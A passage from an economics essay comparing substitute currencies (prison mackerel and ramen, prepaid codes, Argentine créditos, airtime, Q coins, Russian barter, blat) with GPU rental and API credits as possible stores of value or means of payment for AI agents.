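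In *Letter #2*, Keonne Rodriguez describes a similar system at a federal prison camp in Morgantown, West Virginia, in December 2025. Rodriguez, who developed the Bitcoin privacy program Samourai Wallet, had been inside only eight nights, so some of his account is hearsay. The prison shop charged $1.40 for a mack (a pouch of mackerel), but prisoners valued it at about a dollar. Many of the pouches in circulation were too old to eat safely. Laundry cost one mack per garment.

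The shop price puts a ceiling on the value of a mack. If macks became so scarce that one bought more than $1.40 worth of goods, prisoners with money in their accounts would buy more from the shop. Radford's prisoners could not do this when cigarettes ran short. An old mack's value has no floor, because nobody can safely eat it and the shop presumably won't take it back. Its value depends on other prisoners continuing to accept it, so in this respect it is more like a banknote than a cigarette.

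Rodriguez was not sure why prisoners had settled on mackerel instead of stamps, which don't rot and have some value outside. His best guess was that few people want to eat mackerel and that the shop seems to sell it without a limit but allows only 20 of the 78-cent stamps at a time. The prison also limits each inmate's spending to $360 a month, so even prisoners with money have a reason to buy from each other. Prisoners with more macks than they need can apparently sell them to another inmate, who has someone outside send dollars through Cash App or pay into the seller's prison account. At a dollar a mack, the buyer saves 40 cents on the shop price and the seller gets money he can use after his release.

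### Ramen

Prisoners can also switch to a new currency while the old one is still legal and available. Michael Gibson-Light, then a doctoral student in sociology at the University of Arizona, studied a men's state prison in the southern United States from May 2015 to May 2016. *Noodles Supplant Cigarettes as Prison Currency of Choice* (Everett-Haynes, 2016) reports that he interviewed nearly 60 inmates and staff. The prison's shop still sold tobacco, and all but two of the inmates in the study smoked, according to VICE News' *Ramen is the new gold standard in prison currency, study says*. Even so, the inmates valued instant noodles more than cigarettes.

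Gibson-Light attributed this to the prison's food. The prison had gone from serving three hot meals a day to two, plus a cold lunch on weekdays only, according to Connecticut Public's *Ramen Noodles Are Now The Prison Currency Of Choice* (2016). Inmates complained about the size and quality of the meals. Ramen was cheap, filling and easy to store, and it became a measure of wealth. One inmate said a man with 20 "soups" in his locker was doing well.

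A packet of ramen cost 59 cents in the shop but was worth far more in trade with other inmates. The Week's *Food in prisons is so bad that ramen is now the dominant currency among inmates* reports that one packet bought five cigarettes worth $2, and two bought a sweatshirt worth $10.81, or about $5.40 a packet. VICE News reports that six packets bought thermal underwear worth $11.30, or about $1.90 a packet.

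Many of the sellers probably accepted such prices because they were hungry and had no money in their accounts. Anyone with $2 in his account could have bought three packets from the shop. Some of the clothes may also have been second-hand. The prices suggest that ramen worked better as a medium of exchange than as a unit of account, since its value in dollars varied widely between trades.

Ramen and mackerel seem to have worked as money for opposite reasons. Mackerel kept circulating because few prisoners wanted to eat it, while ramen was easy to spend because so many did. But ramen should be more exposed to the problem Radford described, since hungry prisoners eat it. The shop can replace what they eat if someone has dollars to buy more.

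### Prepaid codes

Prisoners in several states used "dots" for payments they couldn't make with mackerel or noodles, such as paying a guard to smuggle in a phone. Dots were the 14-digit numbers on prepaid cards called MoneyPaks, which the US company Green Dot sold in ordinary shops. In the Baltimore city jail, according to a 2013 *Baltimore Sun* report carried by HuffPost, a friend outside bought a MoneyPak, loaded it with between $20 and $500, and sent the number to the prisoner, who often received it on a smuggled phone. The prisoner could pass the number on as payment, and whoever ended up with it could load the money onto a debit card outside the jail. One jail employee said that an inmate might offer a guard $150 to bring in a phone.

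Court cases support this account. In April 2013, federal prosecutors announced charges against 25 people, including 13 correctional officers, in a case about a gang that allegedly controlled smuggling in the jail. According to DEA's *13 Correctional Officers Among 25 Alleged BGF Gang Members And Associates Indicted* (2013), inmates allegedly paid the gang with Green Dot cards, which the gang used to move its profits and buy luxury cars. A later release, the Department of Justice's *Five More Defendants Including Correctional Officer Plead Guilty*, describes a woman outside the jail who bought MoneyPaks for an inmate and sent him the numbers.

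Dots are much better than mackerel for large payments over long distances, but poor for small ones. A MoneyPak's $4.95 fee was about 25% of a $20 load but only 1% of a $500 load. The Guardian's *From pecan pralines to ‘dots’ as currency* (2019) describes how Louisiana prisoners used different kinds of money for different purchases. Tobacco had served as currency in the state penitentiary known as Angola for about a century, until a smoking ban in 2015. After that, prisoners paid for drugs with dots, and for haircuts and laundry with coffee, noodles and mackerel.

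A code is also harder to trust than a cigarette. A prisoner who sells a code can keep a copy, and if he or his friend redeems it first, the buyer gets nothing. A buyer is safest redeeming a code immediately, so codes are less suited than mackerel to being traded repeatedly. Codes also expose prisoners' relatives to extortion. The *Baltimore Sun* report mentions a woman who received pictures of her beaten brother and a demand, sent from a Michigan prison, for $1,000 on Green Dot cards.

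The codes could be traced to some extent, although *The Guardian* calls them untraceable and the US attorney in the Baltimore case said much the same. Green Dot collected identifying information about its account holders, and the *Baltimore Sun* found from court documents that this had helped the FBI locate a suspect's home.

Green Dot could also block codes, and it eventually stopped selling them for reasons unrelated to prisons. Streit (2014), the company's founder and chief executive, told a US Senate committee in *Written Statement of Green Dot Corporation* that fraudsters were persuading elderly people to buy MoneyPaks and read out the numbers. Streit estimated these losses at about $30 million in 2013, or 0.15% of the roughly $20 billion loaded. Blocking suspicious codes had caught too many honest customers, so Green Dot decided to withdraw MoneyPaks from all its retailers by the end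 of March 2015, and prisoners who relied on the codes had no say in the decision.

*The Guardian* was still describing 14-digit codes as current four years later, so either some version had returned to the shops or its sources were recalling earlier years. Prisoners also had other ways to pay. In a later Maryland case, the Department of Justice's *Fifteen Defendants Indicted* lists cash, Cash App, Green Dot cards and other electronic payments among the ways inmates and their helpers allegedly paid correctional officers. All of these move ordinary dollars, and the electronic ones work only if somebody outside the prison has an account.

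## Substitute money under currency controls and cash shortages

Prisons take ordinary money away from prisoners. Governments have restricted whole populations' access to money less severely, by rationing foreign currency, freezing bank accounts or letting cash run short, and people found substitutes then too. Several of these substitutes resemble things AI agents might use. Argentine barter clubs printed their own credit. Phone users in Africa and gamers in China paid each other with prepaid balances bought from companies. Russian factories bartered, and Soviet citizens relied on connections.

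### What a currency control does to prices

A government that controls its currency sets an official price for dollars and limits who can buy them at that price. If the price is too low, people want more dollars than the central bank will sell. Those it turns away offer more to anyone who has dollars, and anyone who has dollars would rather sell to them. They trade in a parallel market, often an illegal one, with its own exchange rate. The premium measures the gap between the two rates:

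premium = (parallel rate − official rate) / official rate

Both rates here are the price of one dollar in local currency.

Argentines call the street price of the dollar the "blue dollar". On 10 October 2023 it passed 1,000 pesos for the first time, while the official rate was 350, a premium of about 186%. A saver with 350,000 pesos could buy $350 on the street. The same pesos would have bought $1,000 at the official rate, but the rules did not let her buy that many. An exporter who had to sell $1,000 at the official rate received 350,000 pesos instead of the million he could have got on the street, so he had a strong reason to understate his sales.

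That December a new government raised the official price of a dollar to 800 pesos. The premium fell to about a third, although the blue dollar rate had hardly changed. A high premium can therefore reflect an unrealistic official rate as much as a sudden rise in demand for dollars. Part of the premium also compensates dealers for risking arrest.

The formula also works for prepaid credits, with the issuer's price in place of the official rate. If a company sells a credit for 1 yuan and a holder resells it for 0.8 yuan, the premium is −20%, a discount. Sellers accept a discount when they would rather have cash, while buyers pay a premium for something they can't get enough of.

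Anyone buying blue dollars is still swapping one ordinary currency for another. People who are short of both have to use something else.

### Argentina's barter clubs

Many Argentines were in that position two decades earlier. The slump of 1998 to 2002 cut the country's output by a quarter, according to Gómez (2022), in *Large-scale currency circuits as anti-crisis mechanism*, and in December 2001 the government limited cash withdrawals from banks to 250 pesos a week. By then a network of barter clubs was running. Valente (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network*, reports that environmentalists and professionals had started it in 1995 with about 30 members, who made things at home and sold them to one another.

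The founders first used mutual credit, in which a member's account balance rises when she sells and falls when she buys. As the group grew, they printed notes called créditos (Gómez 2009, *Argentina's Parallel Currency*). Clubs opened across the country, and people used créditos to buy food, clothes, dental treatment and cars. At the peak, about 2.5 million people traded in some 5,000 marketplaces, according to Gómez (2012, *Sustainability of the Argentine Complementary Currency Systems*). Valente gives higher figures of nearly three million members and some 8,000 clubs.

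In *Secondary currency*, Colacelli and Blackburn (2009) surveyed Argentines in 2002 and 2003 and found that the factors monetary theory predicts helped determine whether people accepted such a currency. The theory was less useful to the clubs for anticipating who would issue it.

Several rival networks printed their own notes. The largest, the Red Global de Trueque, let anyone open a club by asking for the brochures and buying a stock of notes for a few pesos. After that, its leaders had hardly any contact with the club. Some local coordinators used créditos to pay themselves wages, refurbish buildings and give presents to friends and politicians.

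Newcomers also added to the supply of créditos. In late 2001 the clubs admitted many people whom the crisis had made destitute, and lent many of them 50 créditos to get started. If a club of 1,000 members admits another 1,000 who have nothing to sell and lends each of them 50 créditos, it has 50,000 more créditos in circulation but no more goods, so prices rise.

The newcomers were willing to work, but they could mostly offer cleaning and gardening, which nobody in the clubs wanted to buy. Plumbing and electrical work were in demand, but people with those skills had no pesos to buy parts. Food was scarcest, and much of it came from members who bought it in supermarkets with pesos and resold it, against the rules. The clubs therefore depended on the pesos they were supposed to replace. A woman who sold cakes told Valente that she had plenty of créditos but could no longer find ingredients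 to buy with them, and had to use up her pesos.

Forgers did the most damage. In 2002 people were selling packs of counterfeit notes outside almost every large club, and members found it easier to buy a pack than to bake something to trade. By October the Red Global estimated that 90% of the notes in circulation were fake. In one club a litre of cooking oil cost one crédito in December 2001 and 3,500 a year later, so its price nearly doubled every month on average. The network tried to call in all its notes and remove the forgeries, but this was too much work for the coordinators, many of whom left or closed their clubs.

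About half the clubs had closed by the end of 2002, and by December 2006 only about 300 were still open. The forgeries were one cause. In May 2002 the government also began paying 150 pesos to unemployed heads of household with children at school, and once the economy recovered people went back to ordinary jobs.

Gómez argues that governance helps explain why some networks lasted better than others in the same economy. The one that shrank least, in the western suburbs of Buenos Aires, was run by a former entrepreneur who kept fairly tight control of its clubs. It also collected small contributions in pesos, partly to fund enterprises that supplied the clubs with food. Small independent clubs in schools and churches survived too, but did little for their members' incomes. Her explanation is persuasive, though a network with pesos and food to offer had an advantage however well its leader governed.

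### Airtime

Prepaid phone credit, or airtime, had a much sounder issuer than the crédito did, because a phone company would always exchange it for calls. Phone companies did not plan for airtime to become money. Van der Boor, Oliveira and Veloso (2014) found that users began sending it to one another within a country before this became a commercial service.

Pickens (2008), in *Airtime as Remittance*, relays an account of how people in Uganda used airtime to send money. A man working in Kampala wants to send $5 to his mother in a village. He buys a $5 airtime card, calls the woman who runs the village's phone kiosk, and reads her the unused code. She loads the airtime onto her phone, sells it to her customers as calls, and gives his mother the cash, minus a commission. Prisoners in Baltimore later used prepaid codes in much the same way.

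Sending money as airtime was expensive. With a value-added tax of 10%, a $5 card holds about $4.54 of airtime. The card's price also includes the phone company's margin, and the kiosk owner takes a cut. Pickens, who worked at CGAP, a body that promotes financial services for the poor, put the total cost at 25% or more, so the mother would receive at most $3.75. He took this as a sign of how bad the alternatives were, such as giving cash to a traveller and waiting weeks to find out whether it had arrived.

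Paying in airtime cost less when the recipient wanted to make calls anyway. Global Voices' *Kenya mobile money transfer* (2007) quotes a blogger's account of a man who paid a Kenyan bus conductor by sending 50 shillings of airtime to his phone and got 30 shillings back in coins. The fare was therefore 20 shillings, and the conductor had accepted the airtime at face value. Kenya had about seven million mobile phone users at the time and 100,000 people with credit cards, so far more people could pay this way than by card. It is hard to say how many did, because phone companies' records show airtime transfers but not whether they were payments or gifts.

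In Zimbabwe, people came to use airtime as change because it can be split into very small amounts. The country gave up its own dollar in 2009 after hyperinflation and used US dollars and South African rand, but had hardly any coins. CoinsWeekly (2012) describes bus drivers who owed two passengers 50 cents each and gave them a single dollar note to share, which led to fights. Some passengers bought biscuits they could share.

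In Kenya, M-PESA, a cheaper service launched in March 2007, soon took over much of this work. It lets people send shillings by text message and withdraw them as cash from local shops, and it had a million subscribers within six months. Maurer (2012), who spent over five years as a participant in the industry, writes in *Mobile Money* that airtime trading inspired such services and also worried regulators. M-PESA balances are claims on shillings, so people can send money without buying airtime and finding someone to accept it.

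Yet Maurer found that people went on trading airtime after mobile money arrived. Mondato's *The Risks and Rewards of Airtime as Currency* notes that the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, was examining airtime's use as currency in East Africa. Mondato doubted that anyone could realistically control this use, because a transfer to pay a militant looks the same as one to a sister.

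### Q coins

The Chinese internet company Tencent created the Q coin in 2002 so that users of its QQ messaging service could buy ringtones, virtual flowers and magic swords. It sold the coins for one yuan each, about 13 US cents at the 2007 rate, and gave some away to successful players. Credit cards were still uncommon in China, and in 2006 game sites unconnected to Tencent began to accept Q coins as well. Fowler and Qin (2007) report in *QQ* that some people then bought CDs and make-up with the coins, others paid for intimate online chats, and gamblers used them to turn winnings from online mahjong into cash.

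Tencent didn't buy coins back, so people who wanted yuan sold their coins to other users. A small trader would offer coins online for about 0.8 yuan each, take payment by debit card, and transfer the coins to the buyer's account. Sometimes she gave the buyer the username and password of an account with coins in it.

At 0.8 yuan the discount was 20%. The price had risen by as much as 70% in the preceding weeks, which suggests that coins had recently sold for about 0.47 yuan, a discount of more than half. The price rose because the government tried to suppress the trade. In February 2007 the central bank and 14 ministries ordered websites to stop people from buying goods with online credits, and barred users from exchanging the credits for real money, as Mail & Guardian's *China cracks down on ‘virtual money’* (2007) also reports. Tencent cut the number of coins a user could transfer and closed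 its service for converting game winnings into coins, so fewer coins reached the market and their price went up. But buyers had no reason to pay more than one yuan while Tencent sold new coins at that price, just as the prison shop's price limited what buyers would pay for mackerel.

Officials worried about gambling, money laundering and the effect on the yuan. One public prosecutor said that Tencent's Q coin was "challenging the renminbi's status", according to DNA's *Alarm over virtual money in China*. That was an exaggeration. The government estimated that trade in all virtual items, including swords and costumes as well as coins, came to about $900 million in 2006, with about 45% of it in Tencent's items. But Tencent would not disclose how many coins were in circulation, so outsiders could not check whether it was issuing too many.

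Employees could also cheat. In the same month as the price rise, a Chinese court sentenced a former executive of another company, Shanda, to five years in prison over a scheme in which the programmer responsible for a game's assets created extra ones and sold them for $260,000. Someone with the right access to a company's database can do this just by changing a number, whereas forgers in Argentina needed a printing press.

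The 2007 order did not end the trade. China Daily's *China bars use of virtual money for real goods trading* (2009) cites reports that it had been growing by about 20% a year and was worth several billion yuan in 2008. In June 2009 the ministries of culture and commerce went further and ruled that virtual currency could buy only virtual goods and services from its issuer. They also restricted who could issue it and banned people from selling one site's credits on another (Barboza, 2009). The culture ministry was still tightening its supervision of online games in 2016, with limits on how much a player could spend in a single transaction (Marbridge Daily, 2016).

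Tencent said it "resolutely" supported the 2009 rule, and it had already sued the auction site Taobao for letting people sell Q coins at market prices. It preferred to sell the coins itself rather than have them circulate as money. Every coin resold at 0.8 yuan was one that Tencent might otherwise have sold for a full yuan, and thieves were breaking into users' accounts to steal coins. An issuer whose credits become money may gain customers, but it also has to deal with a black market, fraud and scrutiny from the central bank.

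### Factories that paid in coal

Russia had a working currency in the 1990s, but its largest companies still did much of their business without it. Barter's share of Russian industrial sales rose from 7% in 1992 to 54% in August 1998, according to *The Transmission Mechanism to Barter* (Noguera, 2004). *The Russian Barter Debate*, a 1998 PONARS Eurasia memo by the political scientist David Woodruff, gives a range of 50% to 70% for early 1998. Estimates vary partly because people disagreed about what counted as barter.

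Direct swaps were rare, as one would expect with barter. Managers who knew each other arranged chains in which each firm supplied the next, until the last firm had something the first one wanted. Often the chain did not close, and the last firm accepted something it could pass on, such as vodka, cars or a veksel (a promissory note from another firm). Firms and local governments also cancelled debts and taxes against each other.

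The gas and electricity monopolies were central to this. Guriev and Kvassov's *Barter for Price Discrimination?* cites figures showing that the two companies collected as little as 15% to 20% of their revenue in cash in 1996 and 1997. They took the rest in veksels, coal, metal, machinery and even jet fighters.

High inflation is the usual reason for people to abandon a currency, but it can't explain this case. Noguera found that barter grew while inflation and money growth were falling. He suggests that money had become too scarce and borrowing too expensive. In his model a firm needs inputs worth L. It can borrow cash at a real interest rate r, or obtain the inputs through barter at a total cost of cL. It owes tax of T, and barter lets it hide a share φ of that. For a firm that is certain to repay its debts, barter is the cheaper choice once

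r > c − 1 − φT/L

For example, a firm might need inputs worth 100 and owe 40 in tax. Bartering for the inputs would cost it 150 in total but let it evade half the tax. Barter is cheaper than borrowing when the real interest rate is above 1.5 − 1 − 0.2, or 30%, so the firm should borrow and pay in cash at 20% but barter at 40%. Riskier firms will borrow at higher rates, because they won't have to repay in full if they fail. This makes lending more dangerous, so banks may refuse some borrowers at any rate, and those firms have to barter.

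Suppliers may also have preferred to lend goods. A manager can divert a cash loan to a bank account abroad much more easily than he can divert a trainload of coal.

Other explanations emphasise who benefited from barter. Guriev and Kvassov argue that a monopoly can use barter to charge customers different prices, since accepting a poor customer's machinery at an inflated value gives that customer a private discount. *Determinants of Barter in Russia* (2000), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper based on a large survey of firms, links barter to shortages of cash and unpaid debts, and finds that the state was subsidising firms by letting them settle taxes and utility bills without money. These explanations are compatible, because firms without cash needed someone to accept their goods, and gas companies and tax offices were willing to do so.

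Barter was very hard to stop because the state took part in it. At least a quarter of the federal government's revenue in 1997 was not money, so the government could not use it to pay salaries or bondholders. From 1995 the IMF made its loans conditional on ending the practice, but Russia repeatedly ignored or evaded the condition. The IMF blamed a lack of political will. Woodruff (2000), in *Money Unmade*, argues instead that the government had never built the administrative capacity and political support it needed to control the currency. His explanation fits the failed loan conditions better, because promising a lender to enforce cash payment doesn't give a government the means to do it.

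Barter receded after the rouble collapsed in August 1998, and in Noguera's figures it eventually fell back to its 1992 level. Tsukhlo's *99 survey* (2000) reported that by August 2000 factories were replacing barter with cash sales faster than before and expected a record fall in direct barter.

### Blat

Before 1991, Russians had the opposite problem. Most people had roubles, but the shops had little to sell. A popular joke was that the shops were empty but the fridges were full. People filled them through blat, the use of personal contacts to get things that were rationed or scarce. Ledeneva (1998), who wrote the first full study of blat, calls it an "economy of favours" and considers it vital to both ordinary people and the Soviet system.

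Suppose a butcher keeps a good piece of beef under the counter for a doctor. She pays the official price, but she gets the beef because he is doing her a favour. Some months later she finds a hospital bed for his father. A stranger with ten times as many roubles would get neither the beef nor the bed. The butcher and the doctor don't mention a debt, and it would be rude to work out how many kilos of beef equal a week in hospital.

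Favours of this kind can store value for years, but they serve money's other functions poorly. They have no unit, so nobody can quote a price in them. The doctor can't give a plumber the favour that the butcher owes her, although she can introduce the two and vouch for the plumber. Each new contact depends on someone being willing to do that, so a person who has no contacts can't start exchanging favours.

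The authorities couldn't cancel blat because nobody issued it, and they had reason to leave most of it alone. The sociologist Barsukova writes in *Блатной Советский Союз, или Экономика взаимных услуг*, a review of Ledeneva's book, that loyalty to the Soviet system rested on many such workarounds. Blat lost much of its everyday purpose when the state freed most prices in 1992 and goods returned to the shops, at prices many people couldn't afford.

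### Acceptance, cost and control

People accepted these substitutes most readily when someone eventually wanted to use them rather than trade them on. The kiosk owner could sell airtime as calls, and Tencent would always exchange Q coins for a ringtone. A tax office that accepts coal gives it some of the acceptability that taxes give banknotes, which is the comparison Berg made with cigarettes. In most clubs, nobody was obliged to redeem the crédito for goods, so its value depended on other members continuing to bring things to sell. The crédito lost almost all its value in a year, while Q coins traded at a large discount but never became worthless.

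All of the substitutes were more expensive or more laborious to use than money, when people could get money. Some involved a loss of 20% or 25%, while paying with a banknote involves almost none, and the Russian barter chains also took managers' time away from running factories. People put up with these drawbacks while the alternative was worse, and many stopped when M-PESA, a welfare payment in pesos or the return of cash to Russian industry gave them a better option. Q coins are the exception, because regulation ended their wider use while people still wanted to use them.

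Whether a government could stop a substitute money depended mostly on whether it could give orders to a single company. The Chinese government could confine Q coins to Tencent's own shop because Tencent kept the accounts and wanted to stay in business. The Russian government would have had to control thousands of factories, and it was itself accepting payment in kind. Argentina's government never had to act against the crédito, because the clubs could not protect it from forgers. Tencent's control over accounts let it protect its coins much better, and also let it limit transfers when the ministries asked.

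## Compute and API credits as savings and payment

Processor time can't be saved for later. If a chip in a data centre stands idle between midnight and one o'clock, its owner can't sell that hour the next morning, and the idle hour still costs money. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a study of what it costs to run language models, accounts for idle time by dividing a chip's hourly cost by the share of time it is working. A chip that costs 120,000 yuan and lasts three years loses about $0.64 of its value an hour. If it works only 70% of the time, the loss comes to about $0.91 for each hour of useful work.

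Someone who wants to save compute therefore has to save a machine that can produce it, or a claim on somebody else's machine.

### Hardware

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes how to run a large language model on cheap used chips, tracked second-hand prices for two GPUs made by Nvidia, the dominant manufacturer. The V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in May 2018 and $60 in March 2026. The A100 cost $12,000 in May 2020 and $1,900 in March 2026. On average, the V100 lost about 48% of its value each year and the A100 about 27%. The decline speeds up with age, so the A100 may lose value faster in the coming years.

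The chips last longer than these prices suggest. At Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, GPUs do five to six years of intensive work and then several more years of lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). They lose value mainly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip becomes nearly worthless once its power and cooling cost more than its output earns. If those cost 12 cents an hour and the output sells for 10 cents, the owner should unplug the chip even if it still works.

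Investors disagree about how soon this will happen to current chips. Fortune (2025) reports that Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 housing collapse, accused large technology companies of assuming unrealistically long lives for their chips. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Analysts at Alpine Macro replied, among other things, that new software makes older chips more productive. So far in 2026, rental prices have been more consistent with the analysts' view.

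### Rents in 2025 and 2026

The usual benchmark is an hour on an H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, cites an index that fell by 23% between September 2024 and June 2025, as hundreds of new providers entered the market. Demand then caught up, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that one-year rental prices had risen by almost 40% by March 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that rental prices rose a further 22% in the month to 7 September because companies that couldn't get newer chips were renting old ones. In mid-October, advertised prices were much higher than those in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

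| Date | Measure | Price of one H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.36 |
| October 2025 | One-year rentals | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year rentals | $2.35 |
| August 2026 | Ornn trading platform | $2.69 |
| September 2026 | Ornn trading platform | $3.28 |
| October 2026 | Transaction index | $2.74 |
| October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |

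The measures differ too much to combine into one line, but each pair of dates shows the direction of change. In September 2026, a four-year-old chip was renting for more than it had a month earlier, contrary to a standard depreciation schedule.

A shortage of memory chips has added to the cost. SemiAnalysis links the same surge in demand for AI to higher prices for DRAM and NAND, the two main kinds of memory chip. The shortage appears to have affected people who rent machines too. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists the price increases that the cloud company Nebius made on 1 October 2026. Its GPU prices rose by 17% to 21%, with the H100 going from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour. The price of memory rented with ordinary processors rose by about 41%.

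These prices also change a lot from week to week. In the last week of November, the price of the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while that of the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

A GPU can still be a reasonable form of savings if its owner uses it to earn income. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that an H100 cost about $25,000 before a shortage in 2023 pushed the price above $40,000. At $2.74 an hour and 70% use, a $25,000 chip brings in about $16,800 a year. If it loses 27% of its value, as the A100 did on average, the owner loses $6,750 and is still about $10,000 ahead, before paying for electricity, a building, repairs and the rest of the server.

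An AI agent with no principal would find it difficult to earn money by renting out a chip. Somebody else has to house the chip, supply its power and arrange repairs, and that person can also unplug it. A $25,000 chip is also useless for paying a three-cent bill because it can't be divided.

### Claims on future hours

A claim on compute spares the holder from having to maintain a machine. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells blocks of GPU time in advance. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* lists them at $5.97 per H100-hour, compared with $6.88 on demand, so customers save 13% by paying early. But a reservation covers particular hours, and customers who don't use those hours have still paid for them.

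Investors may soon be able to bet on the price of compute without using any. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes futures contracts that the exchange operator CME Group announced in May 2026, subject to regulatory approval, and a rival plan that Nodal Exchange announced in September. Each CME contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month of use of one GPU, and settles in cash. If a buyer locks in $2.50 an hour and the index finishes at $3.00, the buyer receives $365. Settling in cash avoids a problem that *AI Token Futures Market* raises about contracts for the chips themselves. New generations arrive every 18 to 24 months, so a chip could be out of date by delivery.

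Such a contract would protect an agent against rising rents, but it would require a brokerage account, which an agent excluded from finance can't get.

### What the issuers allow

API credits are the claims on compute that agents already spend. OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, updated on 1 January 2026, largely rule out using them as money. Customers may not transfer, sell, give away or trade their credits, and OpenAI can cancel the credits and close the account of anyone who tries. Credits normally expire after one year. OpenAI refunds them only where the law requires it, and can suspend or terminate a customer's credits when it suspends or terminates their use of its services. It also states that credits are not currency, have no equivalent value in ordinary money and give the customer no property right.

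OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* describes a limit on how much credit a customer can save. The limit depends on the customer's "trust tier", which OpenAI bases on past usage and payments. In Japan, credits bought after 13 November 2026 expire after 180 days. To protect holders, Japanese law regulates prepaid credits more strictly when they last longer than six months, and OpenAI probably chose the shorter period to avoid those stricter rules.

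Some customers lose credits unexpectedly when they expire. In *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had lost more than $1,000 of credit posted a reply in which support said the company did not warn customers before their credits expired and could not restore them afterwards.

Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) took effect on 4 March 2024, and the company still posted them in October 2026. They are shorter but set much the same rules. Customers may not transfer or sell credits, paid-for credits expire after one calendar year, and Anthropic does not refund them. Credits also lapse as soon as the customer closes the account. An agent whose operator had died might therefore keep spending the balance for a while, but it would lose whatever remained if an heir closed the account.

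GitLab, a software development platform, calls its credits a "consumption currency", but they expire even sooner. Each user's included credits expire at the end of the month, and the user can't share them. A company can also buy a shared pool, but if it buys 12,000 credits for the year, it gets 1,000 a month, and unused credits don't carry over. Everyone on the subscription can draw on the pool, so a firm's employees can in effect share credits with one another, but they can't use them to pay anyone outside the firm.

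API credit accounts are more like the inmate trust accounts in American prisons than like the mackerel prisoners use as money, because transfers of the balance are restricted. An agent can use its credits to run a model and pay someone with the output, much as a prisoner buys mackerel to pay with, but the agent is then selling a service, not transferring credit. Airtime spread as money because phone companies let customers send it to each other. Tencent also allowed transfers of Q coins at first and restricted them later, while AI companies have restricted transfers of credits from the start.

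OpenAI has made one exception, described in *Gifting credits in ChatGPT*. Under a scheme still rolling out in late 2026, some customers can buy new credits as a gift and receive a claim link. Anyone with the link and a suitable personal account in the same billing currency can redeem it once, within 30 days. Existing balances remain non-transferable, and OpenAI says the links are not money and cannot be exchanged for it.

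A claim link works much like the prepaid codes that prisoners called dots, and carries the same risk that whoever passes it on has kept a copy. It works less well as payment than a dot because it is redeemed for ChatGPT features instead of dollars. If nobody redeems it in time, the refund goes to the original buyer, not to whoever holds the link.

At least one issuer offers more generous terms. Distributive's *Compute Economics*, updated in January 2026, describes a network on which people earn credits by running other people's jobs and can sell the credits back to the company. In the company's example, a customer spends 100,000 credits, worth $31.71, and the network keeps a 20% commission. The people who did the work receive 80,000 credits, worth $25.37, and pay a 25-cent fee to cash them in. These credits are much closer to money than OpenAI's because people can earn, save and sell them.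 But their value follows the dollar, and cashing out requires a PayPal account, so an agent without one could earn credits and spend them on computing but could not exchange them for anything else.

### Dollars or language tokens

An issuer can state a credit in dollars or as a quantity of service, and the choice determines who gains when prices change. Suppose one agent has $1,000 of credit and another has a quota of 100 million language tokens on a model that costs $10 per million, which was OpenAI's list price for text generated by GPT-5. At that price, the two holdings are worth the same.

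If the price falls by 80%, to $2 per million tokens, the dollar credit buys 500 million tokens. The quota still covers 100 million, which anyone can now buy for $200. If the price instead rises by 20%, the dollar credit buys about 83 million tokens and the quota is worth $1,200. Both are worth nothing once they expire.

Expiry also limits how much the first agent gains from lower prices. If it uses 10 million tokens a month and the price drops to $2 per million on the first day, it spends $20 a month, or $240 over the year, and the other $760 expires. It loses most of the gain unless it can find useful work for four times as many tokens. The agent with the quota runs for ten months whatever happens to prices.

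A quota is therefore safer for an agent that mainly wants to keep running, while dollars are better for one with other bills, because nearly everyone else charges in dollars. GitLab's credits work like neither. GitLab sets how many requests one credit buys, which is 8 to GPT-5 mini, 3.3 to GPT-5 or 2.5 to the newer GPT-5.2. A holder who uses the newest model gets fewer requests per credit even if no listed price has changed.

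### Are language tokens already money?

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the cost of running agents, argues that a language token is a factor of production, a medium of exchange and a unit of account. It calls tokens the "de facto currency" of AI because producing them takes costly computation and because providers everywhere bill by the token.

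Tokens clearly fill the first of the three roles, since an agent uses them up in planning and checking its work, much as a bakery uses flour. But billing by the token does not make the token a medium of exchange, just as billing by the kilowatt-hour does not make electricity one. Nobody accepts tokens as payment in order to pass them on. A provider that sells a million tokens receives dollars, and the customer receives text. The customer may be able to sell the text, but its price will depend on its content and hardly at all on how many tokens it took to write.

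He and colleagues also report that weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, grew from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. These figures count text that models read or wrote, not payments from one holder to another, so they are evidence of growing consumption but not of circulation.

The claim about the unit of account is more defensible but still too strong. When a provider charges $10 per million tokens, the dollar is the unit of account and the token measures quantity, like a litre. Tokens would be the unit of account if an agent quoted 50,000 tokens for checking a spreadsheet and the customer could settle the debt in some agreed way. Companies do something like this internally when they give a project a token budget. It would be awkward between companies, because a token from a small model is worth far less than one from a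 leading model. He and colleagues concede in a footnote that tokens, unlike units of ordinary currency, differ widely in usefulness.

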